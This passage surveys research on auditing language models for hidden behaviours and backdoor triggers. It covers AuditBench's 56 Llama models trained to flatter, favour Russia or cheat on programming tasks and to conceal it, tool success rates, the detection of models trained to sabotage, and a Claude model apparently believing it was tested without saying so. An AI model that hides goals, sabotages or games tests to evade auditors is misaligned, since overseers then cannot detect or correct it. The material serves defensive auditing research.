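One model is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, taught in one of two ways, and was trained not to confess it, also in one of two ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. These triggers are more natural than a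 Latin phrase because they don't depend on a particular string.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses, only one of which had to be correct for the investigation to succeed. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. The tool had another model write varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

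The tools that did use activations all worked at one of two middle layers:

| Tool | Layer (of 80) | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 40 | Push the model towards honesty or confession |
| Activation oracles | 40 | Describe a vector in ordinary language |
| Sparse autoencoders | 50 | List the active features |
| Logit lens | 50 | Translate a vector into likely next words |

Their value depended on how the model had been trained. On the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat alone. Steering towards honesty was harmful overall, partly because the models then confessed to faults they didn't have.

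The sparse autoencoder gave the agent good leads on two models, but they helped with only one. The first model was skeptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this once in 16 attempts with chat alone and eight times with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two tools that read no activations. The second model cheated on impossible programming tasks. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

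None of these tools tried to read the early layers, so we can't conclude whether doing so would have helped. In the programming case, the relevant information had already reached layer 50 and the agent failed to use it, so a more complete account of layers 0 to 15 would not have fixed that failure.

### Recent audits of Claude

Anthropic has also tested its pre-release auditing methods. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an automated agent examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. The auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. Coin flips would label all five models correctly one time in 32, so this was probably not luck. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their behavior, which makes them easier to catch than the models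 in AuditBench.

Another recent tool turns activations into prose. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which consist of two language models trained together. One describes a residual-stream vector in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. If V is the model that writes the description and R the one that reads it, training tries to make

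R(V(h)) ≈ h.

A description can help R recover the vector without being true as a human would understand it, although Anthropic reports that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Agents using the tool could also uncover a planted objective without the training data, which suggests that activations can be useful even when auditors have no documents that reveal the objective.

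These methods are best at finding out what the model is doing on an input the auditor already has. Middle-layer reading can do this, and the sleeper-agent probe did it very well, with the same caveats that apply to deception probes. It suits monitoring after release because the monitor detects the trigger's effect when someone types it, even if nobody found the trigger beforehand. Before release, the same monitor can flag nothing across millions of test prompts because none of them contains the trigger.

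### Searching for an unknown trigger

None of these studies has yet found an unknown trigger by examining early layers. Lamparth and Reuel needed triggered prompts to measure the effect of each MLP, and Lasnier and colleagues needed the real phrase to compare with the invented ones. Both groups explained how a model recognises an input they already had.

Antoun's results suggest that an auditor who knows one trigger might look for others by using a feature that detects the known one. In 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible in the 8-billion-parameter model, at least one feature detected both the French and the German trigger. However, the smaller model had no shared features, and Antoun's controls didn't include invented Latin phrases. A shared feature might therefore be responding to Latin at the end of an English text, which would make it of little use for finding a different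 kind of trigger.

So far, sampling from the model has done better than studying its layers. In AuditBench, one tool made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One model, which praised Anthropic's researchers, invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because its training data contained many such users. With this tool, the auditing agent found the praising behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that read activations helped. The tool might work less well for finding a rare phrase in pre-training data, which Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test.

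A researcher who had found a suspicious feature in a middle layer could also search for inputs that activate it. The search requires running the early layers many times, but not explaining them. An explanation would help if it shortened the search. In GPT-2, researchers can already read from the first layer's weights that a head detects "sap" before "iens". Doing the same for Gaperon's trigger would mean combining dozens of small contributions across several layers, and nobody has done it.

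### Ruling a trigger out

Since nobody can test every sequence of tokens, an auditor who finds nothing can only become somewhat more confident. Suppose that a model has a probability p of containing a hidden behaviour, that an audit finds such behaviours with probability d, and that it never raises a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the probability that the behaviour is there is

p(1 − d)/(p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

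If p is 10% and d is 58%, the success rate of the best tool in AuditBench, the answer is 4.5%. For the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, which gives 8%, so the audit would barely lower the auditor's estimate from 10%. A real auditor also doesn't know d, because nobody knows which of these artificial models most resembles one that has learned to hide something by itself.

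Finding and removing one trigger doesn't rule out others either. The Gaperon phrase works in several word orders, and the model contains a second trigger for German. To exclude every string that could set off a backdoor, researchers would need the kind of complete account of the model that Gao wants, including its early layers. The most detailed account so far, by Kulumba and colleagues, covers one known phrase in one model.

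Even a complete explanation of the early layers would solve only part of the auditing problem. Early layers can recognise a fixed phrase, but a condition such as "the user works at Anthropic" may depend on several sentences, and the sleeper agents' response to the year became clear only towards the middle of the model. In the model that favours Russia, the early layers could process every word as an honest model's would and pass on nothing that looks suspicious.
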